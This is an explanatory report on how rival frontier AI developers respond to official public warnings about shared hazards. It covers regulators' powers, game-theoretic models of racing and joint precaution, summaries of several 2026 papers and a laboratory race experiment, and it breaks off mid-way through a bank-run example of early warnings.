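# How competing AI developers respond to a government's public warning about a shared risk

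## What a public warning asks of competing developers

A handful of companies train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These frontier developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, compete for the same customers. Some of the dangers in their work are shared hazards, meaning that one developer's conduct can harm the others and people unconnected to any of them. For example, if one developer keeps a model that is very good at finding software flaws off the market and a rival sells an equally good one, attackers still get the tool and the cautious developer loses the sales.

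A public warning is an official statement, visible to all developers at once, that a shared risk exists or is growing. In June 2026, for example, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would transform attack and defence on computer networks within months. Every developer could read the statement and knew that its rivals could too, but none could learn from it what its rivals would do next. A joint precaution (a burdensome safety measure that rivals take together, or each on condition that the others do) might leave all of them better off. But a developer that acts alone risks a competitive penalty, which is the loss of business and technical lead to companies that don't take the precaution.

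### Warnings, orders, briefings and reassurances

A public warning leaves a developer to choose its response, while an order requires it to comply or go to court. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before the company exported its Mythos and Fable models or gave any foreign person access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An order to all developers would have spared each of them from guessing what the others would do, but this one bound only Anthropic. The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted, so rivals had to rely on Anthropic's account of what it contained. Officials can also make requests, as when they asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners,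 according to the German broadcaster DW.

Officials can share details in a private briefing that they would never publish, but a company briefed alone does not know whether its rivals heard the same thing. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reported that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote in December 2026 that his firm had been briefed on a threat to encryption and could not yet share all the details. People who had not been briefed learned little more than that there was a problem.

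A government may pair a warning with a reassurance, an official statement that the danger is smaller or further off than people may fear. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the National Security Agency called new AI discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption one day in December, and on the same day joined two other government offices in stating that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, since a repair that takes a long time may need to start early. But a company that wants to wait could use the second statement as a reason.

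### Who issues warnings, and with what powers

"Regulator" here means any public body that speaks to developers with authority or official expertise, even if it can't compel them to act. Most of the bodies that warn about frontier AI don't have that power.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, has firm powers over government networks but much less power over AI developers. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, the NSA director is National Manager for "national security systems", which include military and intelligence networks, and can send emergency directives to the agencies that run them, as Executive Gov explained. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA director decide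 which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose whether to give the government up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, and the section authorises no compulsory licensing. Mingyan Liu objected, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the same official sets the classified standard and judges which models meet it, and that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake.

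The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives only to civilian federal agencies, and the directives don't cover national security systems. In June 2026 it gave those agencies three days to patch their most dangerous flaws, partly because AI now helps attackers find and exploit them. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that CISA official Chris Butera acknowledged that the agency has no authority beyond the federal civilian branch and encouraged everyone else to treat the directive as best practice. GAO, which audits for Congress, examined five binding directives that were in effect in 2018, looked closely at 12 agencies, and found that the directives had often strengthened federal security. This finding doesn't apply to advice that companies are free to ignore.

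The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, probably knows the models best. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Yet no law requires anyone in the government or at the developers to listen to it, which Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* treats as a central weakness. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its assessments. It therefore cannot warn the public, however good its tests are.

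Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers. Transformer still judged the institute more influential than CAISI, because OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by the institute, and none found by CAISI, in the documents accompanying their mid-2026 models. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises companies but does not regulate them. The NCSC's chief executive signed the June warning.

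The European Union's AI Office is the exception, because the officials who express concern about a model may later fine its developer. The office belongs to the European Commission, which under the EU's AI Act can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

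### How a warning can change conduct

A warning without legal force can still work through information, common knowledge, the prospect of rules, legal notice, and pressure from customers, insurers and investors.

A public warning most obviously gives developers information, though they often know more about the hazard than officials do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from that gap and proposes that developers report what they know to government and to one another. The December 2026 warning was based on discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. A developer can still learn from such a warning what its rivals have found or what hostile states are doing, but how much it learns depends on how detailed the warning is. In December, the agencies' joint statement did not identify the affected encryption, according to The Paypers'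 *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose each developer has privately concluded that a certain kind of model is too dangerous to sell openly. Each may still believe that its rivals have not noticed the danger, expect them to sell, and therefore sell too. Once officials publish a warning, developers can no longer assume that their rivals are unaware of the danger. They still don't know what their rivals intend to do, and secrecy makes that harder to guess. When the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework on 3 August 2026, it withheld the document, the testing metrics and the starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. A developer could not tell from that announcement what a rival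 would be agreeing to.

Developers may also read a warning as the first sign of regulation, and move early to shape the rules or show that they aren't needed. Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) saw mandatory implications in it because it sets up classified benchmarks and a period of government review before release. Ten days after Trump signed it, the letter to Anthropic showed that officials could compel a developer under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the question of how such action affects industry's compliance. A developer might cooperate more to avoid a letter of its own, or it might share less with the government.

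A public warning can also affect liability. In negligence law, broadly, a company is liable for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, and after an official warning its lawyers will struggle to argue that nobody foresaw the harm. Law firms help spread these warnings. Three weeks after the June warning, Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) relayed the agencies' message that cyber risk is a matter for a company's leaders as well as its technicians. That puts the businesses that run computer systems on notice, but it is much less clear whether a warning addressed to them also counts against the model's developer.

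Finally, a warning may lead other people to press the developer. A bank can ask its AI supplier for proof of testing, an insurer can require the same proof in a policy, and an investor can assign a lower value to a company that looks careless. CISA counts on something like this. FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025) reports that a senior CISA official described its directives to agencies as signals for everyone else. The law-firm alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* notes that federal expectations tend to make their way into contracts and procurement. But a warning can also give customers a reason to buy more AI. In the June statement, the agencies urged organisations to use it in their own defence.

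### The precautions and who pays for them

Developers have several precautions to choose from, and the bill does not always go to them.

- A developer can delay training or release. It bears most of the cost itself, in lost sales and a shrinking lead, while its rivals collect the customers.
- It can restrict access to a model. It then gives up some sales, and the customers it turns away lose a tool that they may have wanted for defence. The June order to Anthropic shut out even the company's own foreign employees.
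- It can submit to outside testing. Taxpayers fund the government's testers, at $10 million a year for CAISI, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart by ABC News' figures. The developer pays in staff time, in delay, and in awkward questions about its training data and the design of its model. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which makes a leak from the tester more dangerous.
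- It can share information about incidents, including near misses. The company that reports takes on the embarrassment and the legal risk, and its readers get the benefit. For this reason Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, wanted Congress to renew the law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats.
- Everyone can upgrade their defences. Developers have to protect their own models and discoveries, but most of the work falls to the banks, hospitals and public agencies whose systems are exposed. The cost depends a great deal on what they must fix first: CISA found that only 1% of federal agencies' vulnerabilities needed a patch within three days, and that more than 60% could wait for the next system update.

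The June warning was almost entirely about upgrading defences. The agencies asked business leaders to patch faster, replace old systems, limit access and rehearse for a breach. They named no AI developer. The closest they came to addressing one was calling on "vendors" to act and asking for products that are secure by design. Officials can therefore warn the public about frontier AI while asking almost nothing of its developers. Upgrading defences also puts a developer at less of a competitive disadvantage than any other precaution, which may be why rivals find it easy to endorse.

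### Why rivals may fail to act

Two developers that have read the same warning may each be considering whether to delay a release. If its rival delays, a developer wins the market by releasing now. If its rival releases, a developer that delays loses the market and the hazard arrives anyway. Both therefore release, and they end up with a danger that each would have accepted a delay to avoid. In this situation, known as a prisoner's dilemma, better information about the rival does not help, because each developer gains by releasing whatever the other does. Somebody has to change what a developer stands to gain or lose, with a fine, a lawsuit, a lost contract or an agreement that a court will enforce.

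Suppose each developer would prefer to delay if the others did, perhaps because it fears that an attack using any developer's model would bring distrust and harsh rules on the whole industry. But none wants to delay alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one where every developer delays and one where none does, and the result depends on what each expects the others to do. A public warning may help a lot here, even without a threat behind it, because it gives all the developers the same reason to delay at the same time.

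Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these situations the developers are in. The answer depends on what each developer would do if it were certain that its rivals would hold back. A company that promises to stop if the others stop is describing an assurance game, but a company that meant to take advantage of its rivals' pause would make the same promise.

With more than two developers, each is tempted to free-ride by benefiting from the others' precautions without taking its own. If four developers circulate reports of their accidents, a fifth can read them all and disclose nothing. Kolt and colleagues would stop this with a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. The rule works because the group can keep its reports from outsiders. It wouldn't work for a delayed release, because if the delay makes the world safer, everyone benefits, including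 companies that kept selling in the meantime.

Even developers that coordinate perfectly may do too little, because they have much less reason to weigh the external loss, the part of the harm that falls on other people, than their own losses. Sometimes the external loss is small. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned of Chinese companies "distilling" American models, that is, training their own systems on the models' outputs, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*. The American developers were the victims, so they didn't need to be persuaded that the harm was theirs. But if criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, most of the loss falls on people other than the developer.

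### How to judge whether a warning worked

The same five questions apply to every case:

1. What did the officials warn of?
2. When did they do it, and how much time did that leave?
3. What did the rivals do together?
4. What did each of them do alone?
5. What would have happened anyway?

Developers' precautions count as joint only if there is some sign that one developer's step depended on another's. A shared statement of support isn't enough, because it shows only that rivals can agree on a text, which requires little of them. Nor is it enough for two developers to adopt the same safeguard in the same week, since each may have planned it independently.

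The last question is the hardest, because governments and developers are usually already acting before a warning comes. By May 2026 all five major American developers had agreed to government tests before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. If one of them handed over a model in July, that would not be evidence that the June warning had influenced it. The same applies to the government's own defences, because Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue new directives to federal agencies on 2 June, nearly three weeks before the Five Eyes agencies published their statement.

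## When a warning changes what rivals do

A warning can change what developers do only if it changes something their choices depend on. The following example shows what that might be, using made-up numbers that are not estimates for any real company.

### Two developers and one precaution

Two developers each decide whether to take a precaution or continue as before, without seeing the other's choice. The precaution costs a developer k = 2, in any unit of money. Unless both take it, a disaster happens with probability p, so one developer's precaution alone does not reduce the risk. The disaster would cost each developer D = 40 and outsiders S = 400, which is the external loss. If only one developer continues, it takes business worth g = 6 from the other.

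The table gives the expected result for one developer. Its rival faces the same table.

| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer takes the precaution** | −2 | −8 − 40p |
| **Developer continues** | 6 − 40p | −40p |

The top right cell shows the outcome every developer fears. The developer spends 2 on the precaution and loses 6 in business, but the danger is as large as before.

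For society as a whole, the two precautions cost 4 in total and prevent expected losses of p × (40 + 40 + 400), or 480p. Joint precaution is therefore worthwhile when p is above 4/480, or 0.83%. This calculation excludes the 6 that one developer may take from the other, because that only moves money between them.

If the developers decided as one company and counted only their own losses, they would compare 4 with 80p and take the precaution when p is above k/D, or 5%.

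But the developers decide separately. A developer that expects its rival to take the precaution gets −2 by doing the same and 6 − 40p by continuing. It does at least as well with the precaution only if 40p is at least 8, so joint precaution is stable only when p is at least (k + g)/D, or 20%.

When the probability of the danger, p, is between 0.83% and 5%, the regulator wants developers to take the precaution, but they would decline even if they acted together. At p = 3%, the precaution would cost each developer 2 and save each an expected 1.2, while sparing outsiders an expected loss of 12. The developers would decline because the precaution costs them more than it saves them, not because they lack information or trust in each other, so a more detailed warning about a 3% danger would not change their decision.

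When p is between 5% and 20%, the developers agree with the regulator but still don't act. At 10%, for example, both would rather lose 2 each by taking the precaution than face an expected loss of 4 each. But if one takes the precaution, the other can continue and come out 2 ahead, so neither can rely on the other without enforcement. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a developer in this range could sincerely endorse a warning and still carry on as before.

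Above 20%, the situation becomes an assurance game. At p = 25%, a developer whose rival takes the precaution loses 2 by matching it and 4 by continuing, so it has no incentive to continue. If its rival continues, it loses 10 by continuing and 18 by taking the precaution. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both developers take the precaution and one in which both continue. In either equilibrium, neither developer can gain by changing its own choice alone.

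At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Anyone above 5% could honestly give that answer, so we can't tell from it whether he was above or below 20%.

### Confidence, competition and penalties

Where both equilibria exist, a developer's choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to its rival taking the precaution. Holding back always means giving up k + g, or 8, compared with continuing. This is 2 for the precaution plus 6, which is a forgone gain if the rival also holds back and a loss if the rival continues. Holding back avoids an expected loss of pD, but only if the rival holds back too. It is therefore worthwhile only if q × pD is at least k + g, so q must be at least (k + g)/(pD). That threshold is 80% at p = 25% and 40%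 at p = 50%.

A warning can change either p or q. Raising the developers' estimate of p from 8% to 18% changes nothing, because cheating is to their advantage at both levels. Raising it from 18% to 25% makes joint precaution possible, but only if q, their confidence that the others will take precautions too, is at least 80%. If p rises to 50%, q needs to be only 40%. A public warning may also raise q, whereas a private briefing could raise p just as much without changing q.

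The more developers there are, the harder it is for each to be confident that all the others will act. For example, if a disaster is possible unless all five developers act, and one developer needs to be 80% sure that all four of its rivals will, it has to be about 95% sure of each rival, assuming that they decide independently.

Fiercer competition makes a given warning less effective. When g rises from 6 to 12, the level of danger at which joint precaution sustains itself rises from 20% to 35%. The level at which the developers would jointly want the precaution stays at 5%, so competition widens the range in which they agree on the precaution but can't sustain it. A warning of a 25% danger, which might have worked before, now fails. A warning of a 50% danger may still work, but the confidence needed rises from 40% to 70%.

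Suspicion can have the same effect. Suppose p is 25% and a developer gains only 6 by continuing alone, but it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that its rival would gain 12, enough to make the rival continue whatever happened. The developer can't be 80% confident that its rival will take the precaution, so it continues too, and two companies that both wanted the precaution may end up without it. An official warning can cause this if it makes the technology look more valuable as well as more dangerous. For example, if buyers conclude that they need the most powerful model for defence, g rises along with p.

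Promises help if breaking them carries a heavy penalty. If both developers commit to the precaution and one that breaks its commitment incurs a penalty F, continuing while the rival takes the precaution yields 6 − 40p − F. Joint precaution is then self-sustaining once p reaches (k + g − F)/D. With F = 4, that threshold is 10%. With F = 6, the penalty exactly cancels what a developer would gain from its rival by cheating, and the threshold falls to 5%, the level at which precaution starts to be in the developers' joint interest.

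This doesn't by itself get rid of the bad equilibrium. If the commitment has an escape clause that releases a developer whenever its rival continues, neither pays anything when both continue, and neither has a reason to go first. The penalty has to fall on any developer that continues, whatever the other does. Then F of 8 or more removes the bad equilibrium, because holding back costs no more than the fine. (At exactly 8 a developer whose rival continues is indifferent, so a careful regulator would go a little higher.)

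A penalty that large would force developers to take the precaution at every value of p. Society wants the precaution when the danger is 3%, even though both developers would lobby against it. But the penalty would also force the precaution when the danger is 0.5%, which is a waste, so somebody still has to judge how big the danger is.

Liability, by contrast, would align the developers' joint interest with society's but leave part of the competitive problem in place. If the developers had to compensate outsiders in full, half each, every disaster would cost each of them 240 instead of 40. Their joint threshold would then fall to 0.83%, the same as society's. But joint precaution would sustain itself only at 8/240, or 3.3%, and above. Between 0.83% and 3.3%, they would both want joint precaution but fail to sustain it.

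### Seeing and trusting a rival

In the example, each developer chooses without seeing the other's choice. If one could take the precaution first, publicly and irreversibly, its rival would follow whenever p was above 20%, because following yields −2 and continuing yields less. The first mover could count on that, so q would no longer matter. If p was below 20%, the rival would not follow, so acting publicly would not change its choice.

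Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, build a model on this logic. Two firms advance a technology, and progress by the leading firm makes possible a disaster that would wipe out both. Each firm chooses when to stop for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the technology never goes beyond a fixed ceiling, the point where a firm would stop even if it believed its rival was not advancing. A firm at the ceiling can stop knowing that its rival will see this and stop too.

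This no longer holds when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops loses business while its rival keeps going, and remains exposed to the disaster until the rival notices. If noticing takes long enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, although stopping together may also be one.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. The outcome depends on how much trust there is:

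- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, because a firm that stops is too likely to have stopped for nothing.
- With medium trust, stopping at once and never stopping are both equilibria. Each firm would stop together with the other, but neither would go first.
- With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the probability that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit. When the odds that a rival is rational are twice the level at which this zone begins, the limit is one in four.

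One would expect faster detection to help throughout, and it doesn't. It makes going first safer, because the rival responds sooner. It also makes waiting cheaper, so a firm that had planned to stop at the same moment as its rival is tempted to hang on until it has proof. In the paper's numerical illustration, take a firm that gives its rival about an 8% chance of being rational. While news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the two firms can still manage to stop together. Between about 2.3 and 0.6 units they always race to disaster. Once the delay is shorter than that, going first pays and the race can end. (The trust required is so low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing with these numbers. It isn't an estimate of how much trust real companies need.)

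The result depends heavily on the assumption that stopping is permanent, and it also assumes that stopping ends the danger. In practice, a developer that pauses a training run can restart it, and models already released do not become safe when development stops. A later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), drops both assumptions. In its model, firms can speed up, slow down, pause and resume, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. There is danger whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh study when firms will "pace", which means advancing no faster than safety does.

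When the hazard of getting ahead is low, only racing is an equilibrium. In a middle range, both racing and pacing are equilibria. When the hazard is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing no longer is. The boundaries depend on how much a firm gains from its own progress (α), how much it loses from its rival's (β), and how fast safety advances compared with a firm at full speed (v). Pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of (1 − v)(α − β), and all-out racing stops being one above (1 − v)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, those boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

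In the first example, both developers continuing always remained a stable outcome, because a precaution taken by only one of them was useless. That outcome doesn't always survive in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, because there the danger depends only on the leader's position. The leader can therefore avoid some of the danger by slowing down, even while its rival races to catch up, and it will give up part of its lead to do so if the hazard is high enough.

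Each firm's threat to race forever if the other speeds up can sustain pacing in the middle range. To measure this effect in the two-developer example, suppose the developers face the same choice repeatedly, a disaster costs money without ending the game, and each developer values the next round at 90% of the current one. If cheating in one round leads both to continue in every later round, joint precaution sustains itself from p = 6.5% instead of 20%. If the cheating takes five rounds to discover, the threshold is about 11%.

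Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern when firms can hide new models until release. A firm that races secretly builds a lead before its rivals can respond, and the longer the delay, the more valuable the lead. In part of the middle range, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it. This is more encouraging than *Racing to Ruin*, where faster detection could backfire because a firm could not undo its stop and feared a rival that would never stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that catches its rival cheating can start racing again.

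### How much faster competition makes developers

The models so far explain when rivals hold back, while *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster they go when they race. In its model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that race get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same share for all three, they would take 69 months, with a 6% probability of catastrophe.

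Only the 69 months and the 6% are results of the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, then chose the strength of competition that would make labs move at that speed. In the 69-month case, labs following the common rule would spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is close to a halt. They make progress only because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months regardless. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than a year, it could cut the risk to 47% at best.

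Gan explains the difference by asking how much danger another month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. Labs deciding together would accept a month that lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, while a racing lab would require 8.3 points. Half a point of the difference arises because each lab counts only its share of the danger it creates, and 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership. Gan fitted the contest to produce the assumed speed, so this split shows how strong the contest would have to be, not how strong it is. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains, on average, less than half of the extra risk from racing.

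The common rule serves the labs' joint interest and does not account for harm to anyone else. It therefore corresponds to the 5% threshold in the two-developer example, at which the developers would act if they decided jointly. A regulator that also counted harm to others might want a stricter rule.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, and concludes that it will not slow the race because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed. This is true almost by definition in the model, because the research share is the only thing a lab chooses and the accord doesn't limit it. The model is more informative about how audits might affect safety. If they led every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the catastrophe probability would fall from 75% to 54%. But labs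 would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, because racing faster is less dangerous when more is spent on safety. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work or whether they would build trust between labs, which could change the outcome in both papers by Fudenberg and Koh.

In Gan's model, if one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share by itself, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. A working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn seems more hopeful. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the paper finds that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all may end up better off.

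A condition in Gan's appendix may explain why such results can differ. When one lab slows a little, its rivals slow too if the prize for leadership is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway, and they speed up if it is small. How large the prize has to be depends on the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, it must be more than three times what each lab keeps, and with four, more than eight times. So a promise that slows a race between two companies might have no effect, or do harm, in a race between four. In the cases each paper examines, more competitors make the race more dangerous. In Gan's calibration, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

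### Whether a greater danger slows the race

In a public warning, a government usually says that a danger is larger or closer than people thought. The models predict different effects from such a warning, and this is the most important difference between the models for anyone who hopes to slow a race with one.

In Gan's model, news that the hazard is larger should slow the labs, provided that the prize stays the same. Each month of delay then removes more of the hazard, and a racing lab reaches its 8.3 points at a lower speed. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive, the labs race faster and lose between 26% and 34% of the gain in safety. An official reassurance could have a similar effect.

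Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of the danger makes no difference at all. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work that people do. The one that deploys first pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gets most of its value V while the follower gets a share s, which Tan expects to be close to zero. With probability 1 − π it is unsafe and each player loses D. Their expected payoffs are:

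- Leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: sπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Leading therefore beats following once V exceeds I/((1 − 2s)π), however large D is. With the illustrative values I = 1, π = 80%, s = 0 and D = 40, a player would rather lead than follow once V exceeds 1.25, but deploying is worth its risks only once V exceeds 11.25. Tan calls the interval between these two values the "suicide region". A bigger disaster widens it by raising only the upper end, which moves to 21.25 if D doubles to 80. Tan concludes that even a real but limited disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

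The same cancellation occurs in the right-hand column of the two-developer table. When the rival continues, 40p appears in both rows, so a developer is 8 better off continuing at any level of danger. Tan's model in effect consists of that column. If a player holds back, its rival deploys at that moment with the same chance of disaster, so holding back does not reduce the risk. A larger danger makes a difference only in the left-hand column, where the rival also holds back. Tan assumes that safety research raises π over time, so both players would gain if both waited. But the model compares leading and following at one fixed date, which leaves out this gain.

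Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches the opposite result, with mutual restraint becoming stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference to their modeling players who have not yet started racing, whereas in his model the race is under way and each player assumes the other will accelerate. That explanation is reasonable as far as it goes, but it also means we can learn little from his result about a warning that makes each side think the other might stop.

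Tan also finds that a developer has an extra reason to deploy first if it believes its own safety work is better than its rival's. Such a developer expects a higher chance of disaster for everyone if the rival deploys first. This "saviour premium" equals D multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of safety, so it grows with the size of the disaster. Officials ought to worry about this result, because persuading such a developer that the danger is worse than it thought may make it go faster.

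In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms choose whether to release an AI model now or to test it privately and decide later. Releasing first wins a larger market share. It also reveals whether the model is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Because both firms build on similar technology, each can learn something about its own model from the other's release.

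When the probability that a model is unsafe is low, competition makes firms release earlier than would maximise their joint profit. As the risk rises, competition makes them release later than that, because each would like the other to test the risk by releasing first. At high enough risk, nobody releases early, whether the firms compete or cooperate. Sometimes early release is one of several equilibria, and a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to. The authors call this a race driven by fear of missing out. A warning might be enough to prevent such a race if it changed what each firm expected of the other. Otherwise, the authors would look to liability rules, a smaller first-mover advantage, or direct regulation.

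Much of the disagreement is about whether a developer that holds back while its rival continues makes itself any safer.

| Model | What happens as the danger grows | The assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-developer example | Nothing changes until 20%, then joint precaution becomes possible | A lone precaution has no effect |
| Gan | Labs slow down if the prize stays the same | Each lab's own speed adds to the danger |
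| Fudenberg and Koh, September | Only racing, then racing or pacing, then pacing | The leading firm sets the danger and can lower it by slowing |
| Tan | Players race regardless, and some race harder | The rival will deploy anyway, at the same risk |
| Choi and colleagues | Early release, then too little release, then none | A firm can wait, learn from its rival's release and withdraw an unsafe model |

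Different hazards fit different rows. If the danger is that criminals will get a hacking tool, and two companies have equally good ones, it makes little difference if only one company withholds its tool, much as in the example. If the danger is that a developer will lose control of its own system, that developer might reduce the danger by slowing down even if nobody else does. Developers would therefore learn more from a warning that specifies the kind of danger than from one that gives only its size.

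### Falling behind in a laboratory race

These models assume that players work out their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment to see what people do. They matched participants in pairs and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step. Unsafe moved a player forward by 1.5 steps and earned more immediately, but each Unsafe choice raised that player's risk of a setback, which could happen only to a player who won or tied. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending with each further round. Someone who always chose Unsafe faced a setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

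Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60%, and a separate test of each participant's appetite for risk did not predict that participant's choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs. The clearest was that participants tended to copy an opponent's Unsafe choice. Other things equal, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it later.

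The effect in the paper's title is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, with leaders slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers found all these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns need to be tested on new data.

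If the patterns hold up, they suggest that a warning does more by changing what developers expect of each other than by raising the estimated danger from high to very high. That would fit the assurance game, where q matters as much as p. But in the experiment, the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so choosing Safe protected a participant whatever the opponent did. A developer facing a shared hazard often can't protect itself this way. The experiment also can't show how people react to news that a danger has grown, because each group's maximum risk stayed the same throughout.

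## Timing, precision and credibility of a warning

Officials who decide to warn developers must also choose when to do it and how precise to be, and developers must decide whether to believe them. Even if the danger is real and large, a warning may come at the wrong time, leave developers unsure what response would be enough, or seem exaggerated.

### An alert that sounds only when disaster is certain

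*Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) describes a situation in which a regulator does better by promising to speak a little later than by speaking as early as it can. One of the paper's main cases is the bank run. Depositors may all withdraw from a sound bank because each expects the others to, and the withdrawals then bring it down. Basak and Zhou call this a panic. They look for an announcement that would prevent it even if depositors always reached the worst outcome possible among rational people.

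Their simplest example has two players and two periods. Told as a bank run, it has a bank in one of three states, and neither player knows which. In the bad state the bank fails whatever they do, and in the good state it survives whatever they do. In the medium state, which is the likeliest, it fails if at least one of them "attacks", meaning withdraws. In period 1 each player either attacks, which is irreversible, or waits. A player who waited chooses again in period 2, without having seen what the other did. An attack in period 2 costs an extra c if the bank fails. One player's payoffs are:

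| | Bad | Medium, other player attacks | Medium, other player never attacks | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack at once** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Wait, then attack** | 1 − c | 1 − c | 1 | 1 |
| **Never attack** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the regulator announces nothing, it makes no sense to wait and then attack, because the player learns nothing in the meantime and may lose c. So each player either attacks at once or never does. Suppose the chances of the bad, medium and good states are 10%, 80% and 10%. A player who expects the other to stay gets 1.8 on average by staying and 1 by attacking. A player who expects the other to attack gets 0.2 by staying, so attacking is better. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to stay, and also for both to attack, which is the panic.

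Revealing the state at the start wouldn't let the regulator prevent the panic. Players who learn that the state is medium can still both attack, each because the other does. Telling them only that the state isn't bad wouldn't prevent it either, as long as the medium state is at least as likely as the good one.

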